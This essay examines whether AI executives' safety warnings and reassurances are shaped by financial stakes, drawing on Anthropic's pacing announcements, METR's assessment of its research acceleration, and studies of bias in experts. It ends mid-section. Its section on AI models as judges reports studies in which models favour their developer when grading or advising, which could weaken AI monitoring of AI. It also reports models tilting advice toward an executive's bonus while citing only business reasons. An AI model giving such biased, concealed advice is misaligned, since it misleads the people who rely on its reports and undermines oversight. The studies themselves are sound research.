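Seeking regulation is a more sensible plan, but it is risky because a government that believes a company's warnings may act against that company. In June 2026, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. President Trump was also unlikely to support a protective law, because he called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". But Rolfes thought the companies were looking ahead to the November midterm elections, after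 which politicians might be friendlier to regulation. A large company that expected to pass the tests could reasonably hope to gain from regulation.

Alexander therefore has a strong case against the idea that the warnings are a marketing trick. His case is weaker against Andreessen's claim of a coalition between believers and profiteers, because most of the people issuing warnings in such a coalition would mean them.

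### Who would gain from Amodei's plan

Amodei published his first essay in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Besides the agents' attack, he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build better AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

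Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), published that same month, he had already said that insiders' warnings were more than marketing, but that their belief was no reason for anyone else to share it. He objected that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. Under the plan, the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the IPO.

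The proposed agreement on pace could benefit Anthropic too. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of it would need government support because of legal obstacles. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its position. Companies agreeing to limit output for profit would want the same legal permission.

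An honest person would also have a reason to ask for coordination, as Roger Dearnaley explained in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and about 60% if another company does. Although Anthropic's 20% chance of disaster is alarming, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals. If the figure were 70% for both, stopping alone would make no difference by this calculation. An executive's stake gives him a reason to overestimate the difference in safety, even if he doesn't want to understate the overall danger of AI.

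Some of Amodei's proposals would not help a company mainly interested in protection, which would usually want one national law and less liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that federal law should be primarily a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. These passages count against the theory of capture, although supporting a principle in an essay is much easier than accepting it in a law.

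### A delay that raised the share price

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones.

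The delay is probably a smaller sacrifice than it looks, which makes it weaker support for the warnings. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it slightly too low.

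The waiting period would do more. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates for different lengths of wait, assuming companies apply the wait to every new model.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Amodei proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, the proposed wait would delay superintelligence by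 much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying than it seems. If research hardly slows, the company loses little of its lead, although it could still lose sales by releasing the model later. Outsiders cannot easily check what it gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. That explanation fits less well with Anthropic moving over 100 people away from building models.

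Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Each co-founder held roughly 240 million shares before the IPO, and the rise added about $1.8 billion to the value of a holding that size. Perhaps investors thought that Anthropic's models must be very powerful, or that the delay made a disastrous accident less likely. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. The shares had been volatile, dipping below the IPO price of $83 a week earlier.

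A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. Amodei's announcement doesn't clearly qualify, because his shares gained value when he made it. His expectations beforehand matter more for judging his sincerity, and he could not have been confident that investors would welcome a delay to the next product.

### What Altman and Huang stood to lose

Altman at first supported Amodei's call. In September, he argued for a slower pace and acknowledged that AI could escape human control. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

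By October, Altman was stressing the benefits of AI. He told *Politico* that society should accept some bad consequences in return for those benefits and wide public access to AI, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026). Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026) reports that these consequences included scams, hacks and other misuse, and describes his remarks as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower development. Sunil's *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (2026) notes that he still ruled out accepting catastrophic risks and loss of control.

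Altman's position suits OpenAI commercially, since the company earns money from wide access while scam victims bear most of the losses. But he was mainly making a judgement about values, because two people can agree on how many scams AI will cause and disagree about whether its benefits justify them. His stake is a reason to be careful about letting him make that choice for the victims, but it is weaker evidence that he misjudged the number of scams. The distraction theory also doesn't explain his remarks well, because he openly discussed present harms and asked people to tolerate them.

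*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up". His financial interest is easier to identify, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run AI models, and a binding limit on development would probably reduce their orders. He would gain nothing from a law that protected Anthropic from start-ups, because start-ups buy chips too. He therefore has a financial reason to dismiss the danger whether it is large or small, so his dismissal is weak evidence that it is small. The same is true of dismissals by investors in young companies and developers of openly published models, who would bear new costs without gaining protection from competitors.

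Huang's view raises a difficulty for Rolfes, who thought suppliers such as Nvidia could benefit when a few large, safety-minded companies dominate the industry. If Nvidia expected to benefit greatly from this, Huang would have had reason to welcome the warnings.

### Careers and donations on the worried side

Sinclair's remark about salaries applies to safety researchers as well as to investors. A researcher whose grants and reputation depend on the danger being real would find it hard to conclude that the danger is small. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, mocked safety researchers by imagining a country that pays "Drone Safety Researchers" vast sums to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people,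 instead of paying aviation experts to study realistic accidents.

Money is a weaker explanation for warnings from researchers who could work at an AI company instead. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and rivals offer the best engineers tens or hundreds of millions. Someone with those skills who chooses a nonprofit usually accepts less pay. They may care more about their status among people who share their views, and about the years they have already spent on the subject.

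Karpf argued that an evaluator who sits at a desk in Anthropic's office and earns a fifth of what the staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. The prospect of a higher salary gives such a person a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even though they also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general, because that danger makes their work important.

Donations can have the same effect. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety organisations, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and the donations promised by Anthropic's co-founders could make its shares a major source of money for the field. Even without giving instructions, if donors prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans, those groups will grow faster than groups that want the company to stop. They will also find it harder to publish a conclusion that would reduce the value of their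 donors' shares, even if a particular donor is simply funding what they believe in.

So far, this has not silenced criticism. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said the 14-day wait would slow the car only to about 85 km/h.

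Rivals have the most obvious reason to raise the alarm. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded his own AI company, xAI, that same year. A pause would have given him time to catch up. He endorsed Amodei's plan in September 2026, when his company was competing with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, before he co-founded OpenAI, so rivalry can explain the timing of some of his warnings better than it can explain why he was worried.

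### Which way a stake pulls

Predicting how a stake will bias someone requires considering how that person's money or position would change if people believed a particular claim, because the same person can gain from one warning and lose from another.

| Who is speaking | "AI is so dangerous that everyone must slow down" | "The leading company is too careless" |
|---|---|---|
| Executive or shareholder of the leading company | no clear prediction | plays it down |
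| Executive of a rival that is behind | talks it up | talks it up |
| Chip seller | plays it down | plays it down if it could reduce orders |
| Start-up that new rules would burden | plays it down | no clear prediction |
| Safety researcher who depends on grants | talks it up | talks it up, unless the money or the next job comes from that company |

A general slowdown could hurt the leading company's executives by delaying sales of new products, or help them by preserving their lead and keeping out competitors. An outsider who doesn't know which effect is larger can't use the executives' shares as a reason to dismiss or believe a warning like Amodei's. Altman and Amodei hold similar positions at competing companies but disagreed in October about how much risk to accept, so the position alone did not determine their views.

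Executives' interest is much clearer when someone proposes to replace them or to restrict only their company. If an executive trusts his own company most, even his sincere warning about AI can then become an argument for leaving him and his company as they are.

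## How far stakes shift expert judgement, as measured

To measure how far a stake shifts a judgement, researchers need people with different interests to answer the same question. They have done this mostly in courts, accounting and medicine. The evidence for AI is thinner, and much of it concerns Anthropic because outside evaluators compared the company's statements with its internal data in 2026.

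### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

American courts often hear from psychologists, usually hired by the prosecution or the defence, about how dangerous an offender is. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from case files. The experts believed the consultation was real. The researchers chose at random which experts would think they were working for the prosecution and which for the defence.

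The experts used two standard scoring systems. The PCL-R measures psychopathy and requires the scorer to judge traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend, mostly from facts such as his age and earlier convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was wider on the PCL-R, where it reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

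Both groups of experts received a fee and had no other stake in the verdict. Their training and scoring manual evidently did not protect all of them from bias. The difference between the two systems supports the earlier point that judgements on vague questions are easier to sway, since a scorer has more freedom in judging remorse than in counting convictions. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Because the gap is between averages, many experts may also have been unaffected by their assignment.

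### Auditors with a client

A company pays the auditor who judges whether its accounts are fair. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) put participants in a similar position. They all read the same information about a fictional company for sale, and each played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors first gave a valuation for their client to use, then a private one, and were rewarded if the private valuation was close to impartial experts' estimate.

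The private valuations also leaned towards the client. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), an earlier article on this line of research, put the private valuations of sellers' auditors about 30% above those of buyers' auditors. For a company worth around $100 million, that is roughly $113 million against $87 million. Because the participants stood by their valuations when they were paid only for accuracy, Moore and colleagues concluded that they believed them, much as the securitisation managers seem to have believed in the housing market.

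Most of these "auditors" were students, but the 2002 article also described an experiment with practising auditors, who judged whether a company's treatment of some ambiguous transactions complied with accounting rules. They were about 30% more likely to approve the treatment if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for an outside investor. The effect in real audits could be larger, because having a client for ten years is a much stronger tie than imagining one, or smaller, because auditors there risk lawsuits and losing their licences.

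### Sponsored drug trials

In medicine the stakes are real, and the evidence covers thousands of studies. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which assembles medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to conclude in its favour. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The review had too few studies to tell whether sponsorship affected findings on side effects.

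Sponsors weren't assigned at random, and companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even without bias. But this doesn't explain why the written conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did.

Sponsored trials did as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore suspected causes that such checks miss. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak dose of a rival's, or publish only the outcomes that came out well. Each trial may be sound, but a reader who sees only the published results will still overrate the drug.

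### What carries over to AI

A role that lasts a day can shift a trained person's judgement, so a person can be biased about AI without having a founder's fortune. These studies do not show how much the effect grows with the money. An executive with billions at stake might be much more biased than a psychologist with a day's fee, or most of the bias might come from simply having a side. The debating experiments suggest the second, since the debaters had very little to gain from believing their side.

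The effect on a probability also depends on how widely experts already disagree. Suppose a typical expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and someone one standard deviation more worried puts it at 15%. Two groups with opposing interests, centred on 5% and separated by 0.85 standard deviations, the largest effect in the forensic experiment, would then give about 3% and 8% (calculated in log-odds, a scale that suits small probabilities). The starting figures are invented, but they show that an effect of this size could more than double an estimate, though it could not by itself turn 50% into 1%.

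All three kinds of judgement could be checked against something. Murrie and colleagues could compare many scores of the same file, Moore and colleagues had impartial valuations, and drug trials have counts of patients who recover. No such check exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so any bias is hard to measure. If insiders say 2% and outsiders say 10%, at least one group is wrong, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

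The drug trials may be the closest parallel, because an AI company also decides which tests to run on its products and which results to publish.

### Surveys of AI researchers

One could look for the effect in AI by comparing the risk estimates of people at AI companies with those of people elsewhere, but the largest surveys cover AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents who had presented papers at major AI conferences, according to Alexander. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

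Alexander used these figures to argue that company employees are no more alarmed than outsiders. The figures show that worry is common among researchers who are mostly academics, but he gave no equivalent figure for company staff to compare them with. Amodei's 10% to 25% fits the survey, but the far lower worry of Yann LeCun, who also runs an AI company, does not, so individual executives can be cited in support of either theory.

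Small differences between employers would be hard to interpret, because the wording of a question can also affect the answers. In an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers by the same group, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the share who gave a terrible outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across different wordings.

As noted earlier, people choose employers partly based on their own beliefs, and a breakdown by employer would also reflect that. Suppose half of researchers put the risk at 2% and half at 20%. If 40% of the optimists but only 20% of the worried group join AI companies, company staff will average 8% and everyone else about 12%, even if owning shares has no influence on anyone's estimate.

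The reverse can happen at a company that recruits people who worry about safety. If 40% of the worried and 20% of the optimists join, staff will start with an average estimate of 14%, against nearly 10% outside. If owning shares then lowers the staff's estimates by four points, a survey would find almost no difference between staff and outsiders and miss a large bias. To separate the effect of recruitment from that of share ownership, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they received their shares, or compare employees whose holdings differ for reasons unrelated to their views.

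### METR's look inside Anthropic

A more direct test compares a company's statements about a specific question with an outsider's reading of the same data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this at Anthropic in 2026. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free computing to run them, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

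METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has learned to control them, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project.

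The first disagreement was about evidence. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

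In August, Anthropic published another risk report, which said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

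METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report therefore understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold but, in METR's opinion, not how dangerous its models were.

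That review appeared on 5 November together with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

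Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In the main statistical analysis, a combined score from many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models cut the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

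| Date in 2026 | Source | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | faster, but less than 2 times |
| August | Anthropic's private version | just under 2 times, possibly more |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | about 2 times |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | threshold of 2 times met, judging by expected models |

Staff gave a much higher figure. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra showed that enthusiasm is only one possible explanation for this estimate.

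Better models come from better methods and more computing power. If the growth of computing power does not speed up, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. New methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so two to three times the output needs four to nine times the work. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the work needed rises to something like ten times as much. Cotra stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

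### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company amended its registration statement to warn that it might soon meet the threshold, adding that it had not found that any current model exceeded it. Eight days later, the company announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

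The day before that second amendment, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner thought both statements could be true, because one was about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Cotra had already interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy counts expectations as well as observations, so the company could have reached that conclusion before any released model had shown the full speed-up.

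### Bias, caution or timing

Some of the change between August and November came from new data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate based on test scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But new data cannot explain why the public and private versions of the August report read differently, since both described the same models at the same time.

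Caution accounts for part of that difference. The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and Anthropic suspected that even this was too high. The sentence may still have been true in October. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The policy's threshold, however, depends on whether the total pace has doubled and AI is a plausible reason.

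A defensible sentence can still mislead. Suppose Anthropic's central estimate was 1.95 and Anthropic was about as uncertain as METR later was, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 1.3 and 3. The chance that the true figure was above two would then be about 46%. Even if Anthropic's suspicion lowered that chance to 30%, "not yet" would be a confident way to describe it.

Bias could explain why the company chose the more reassuring wording. The miscounted survey answer in February had also made the evidence look more reassuring than it was. But two slips are weak evidence of bias, because if each were equally likely to go either way, both would fall on the reassuring side a quarter of the time.

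It is also unclear which wording served Anthropic's interests. Crossing a safety threshold can bring new restrictions and alarm regulators, but faster research is attractive to investors, and Mowshowitz read the original registration statement as putting self-improving AI at the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic told prospective shareholders about the threshold before they bought, although METR had published its findings by the time of the second amendment and saying nothing would have looked odd.

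People outside Anthropic provide the best evidence against a strong bias in what its staff believed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September. These outsiders had less to gain from a low estimate than Anthropic's staff but gave lower ones, probably because they had seen less of the data.

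Anthropic's private estimate in August was within a few per cent of METR's in November, a trivial difference when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. On this question, the company's private belief seems to have been about right and its public statement somewhat too reassuring. However, METR worked from Anthropic's own records, so any bias in them would have affected its estimate too. The speed of research is also much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, so an accurate estimate of research speed is only weak evidence that the company judges catastrophic risk accurately.

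Readers cannot repeat the comparison. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This could be a safety reason, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, but it is plainly also a commercial one.

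Sam McCandlish oversees Anthropic's safety policy and holds a co-founder's stake in the company. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from the internal report and had little confidential information to reveal.

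### AI models as judges

An AI model owns no shares, so it might seem like a neutral source of advice about AI companies. Companies already use models this way. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own model, reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their developers. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. The answer should not depend on which company the user names, because the bubble concerns the whole market. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user named Anthropic than when the user named OpenAI. They also favoured Anthropic when a user quoted a critical post that tagged one company or another and asked about the prospects of achieving human-level AI with language models.

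OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on these two questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In the investment test, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely mentioned that the estimate was biased. A reader who saw the conflict mentioned might easily assume that the model had corrected for it.

Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI showed some favouritism when grading. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers all written by one model but labelled as coming from different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as an old Claude model's than to those labelled as a GPT model's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

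Many of these biases were small, and the comparison between developers is not quite fair because the researchers designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first. A model that shows no bias may have no preference for its developer, in which case the test shows little about whether it would set a preference aside. Betley and colleagues warned that even a subtle preference for models from the same company would undermine the use of AI to monitor other AI. This would be true even if nobody had introduced the preference on purpose.

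In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) studied whether a model's advice shifts when it affects the boss's pay. They asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either $9.84 million, slightly above the target, or $9.77 million, which would require a cut of at least $30,000 to secure the bonus. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All versions told it to be objective and consider the company's long-term value.

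When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1% of the budget, or about $6,000, compared with 3.5% for models that reported to the board and 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. Some increase is reasonable, since any adviser might worry about a company that is about to miss a target. The sign of loyalty to the chief executive is the gap of 3.8 percentage points between the models that reported to the chief executive and those that reported to the auditor. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time, so on its own it is suggestive at best.

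Two further checks strengthen the case. The bonus made no detectable difference to advice about buying equipment, which would not have affected operating income. When So and Imas kept the reporting line the same but gave the bonus to another executive, the increase fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The models seem to have responded to whose bonus it was as well as to the company's target.

In one trial, a model's reasoning included the fact that the cut would earn the chief executive his bonus, followed by a statement that the bonus should not drive the decision. The recommendation he received favoured the cut and gave only business reasons, such as the departure of a lead chemist, so a director reading it would have seen no sign that the bonus had come up.

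Only five of the eight models showed a clear effect. The other three came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Imas works at Google DeepMind. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight models, several of which were old by the time of the experiment in April 2026, so the average may not apply to current models. The sums were also small, and the decision had nothing to do with safety. But an AI company that asked its own model whether to delay a launch would combine both situations, because the model would be assessing its developer's product for an executive whose wealth depends on the answer.

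## How much weight a conflicted judgement deserves

Logic textbooks usually treat the ad hominem argument, which attacks a speaker instead of answering what he said, as a fallacy. An AI executive who calls a model safe could cite this rule against anyone who mentions his shares, and he would be right that owning shares does not prove him wrong. But listeners cannot check much of what he says about safety, so they need some way to decide how far to believe it.

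### Arguments and testimony

Suppose the executive argues that a model is safe because it failed every test of its ability to help with a biological attack. Anyone can ask whether failing those tests would make the model safe, and the answer doesn't depend on the executive's financial stake. But the argument also assumes that the model did fail the tests and that the company didn't leave out any the model passed. If outsiders cannot see the results, they have to trust the executive on both points.

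In *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, Bondy (2016) defends this kind of doubt. People are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain, so someone's word normally counts as evidence. A vested interest weakens that evidence, and a listener with no other information about a premise can reasonably stay sceptical of it. Bondy doubts that a speaker's interests could ever count against the inference from premises to conclusion.

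Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that people hardly ever make the mistake the textbooks describe. One of his examples is a climate scientist who told an audience that people with much to lose from new policies were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. The scientist later agreed with Hitchcock's suggestion that this was a warning to examine the criticism carefully, but his first answer had been that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth, which sounds closer to the textbook mistake. Hitchcock accepts that bias cannot prove a position wrong, so it would be an error to conclude that AI is harmless because companies profit from alarm, or that it is dangerous because they profit from calm.

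The charge of bias can also become too easy to make. Krabbe and Walton give an example in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993). Wilma argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have accused her of helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is fair, but that it only gives Wilma more to prove. She must be able to meet that burden, for instance by citing an independent investigation. Critics can likewise say that Dario Amodei is protecting his shares when he sounds calm and his company's lead when he sounds alarmed. Either charge could be right, but a critic who would dismiss him whatever he said is no longer treating his statements as evidence.

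Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past success. Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who shows no sign of bias more than one who is clearly biased.

The listener usually has more evidence to use with AI. He can notice whether an expert answers objections, though Goldman warns that well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are. Past success may be the best guide, since some predictions can be checked later. Someone living in 2000 could not check a prediction that Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Nobody can usefully wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right about it, but an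 executive who has repeatedly forecast test results or security failures correctly has earned some trust on such questions, regardless of his financial stake.

### What reassurance and a warning are worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. A disinterested judge calls 95% of the safe systems safe, but also 20% of the unsafe ones. A conflicted judge, who loses money when he calls a system unsafe, calls 99% of the safe systems safe, but also 70% of the unsafe ones.

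| Judge | Systems he calls safe | Share of those that are unsafe | Systems he calls unsafe | Share of those that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 800 | 5% | 200 | 80% |
| Conflicted, loses by warning | 932 | 15% | 68 | 88% |
| Conflicted, sometimes gains by warning | 780 | 18% | 220 | 27% |

The chance of danger falls from 20% to 5% when the disinterested judge says "safe", but only to 15% when the conflicted judge, who would lose money by warning, says it. The conflicted judge's reassurance is still slight evidence of safety, so a listener who takes it as a sign of danger has overcorrected for the conflict of interest.

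The conflicted judge's warning is stronger evidence than the disinterested judge's. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much a report should change a listener's belief, is the probability of the report if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The conflicted judge calls about 30% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones "unsafe", a ratio of 30. The disinterested judge's ratio is 80% to 5%, or 16. But the conflicted judge misses 140 of the 200 unsafe systems, so his silence is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

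His warnings lose most of their value as evidence if he can also profit from raising alarm. Suppose he still misses 70% of the unsafe systems but now calls 20% of the safe ones unsafe, perhaps because he hopes for rules that would hold back competitors. The likelihood ratio of a warning falls to 1.5, and the chance that a system he warns about is unsafe is only 27%.

A listener may not know whether a judge profits from raising an alarm. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of this, a warning should leave him 72% sure of danger. If he thinks the chance is 50%, it should leave him 42% sure. Even a small suspicion matters because safe systems are common, and a judge who profits from alarm would give many false warnings about them. An executive who reports a serious flaw only in his own company's product gives less cause for suspicion than one who says the whole industry must slow down.

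Nobody knows the real rates for AI executives, and they cannot be taken from the measured effects of stakes in other fields. To use the method, a listener has to ask how likely the executive would have been to say the same thing if it were false. The answer can differ from one statement to the next, so a single rating of the executive's trustworthiness is not enough.

### When several insiders agree

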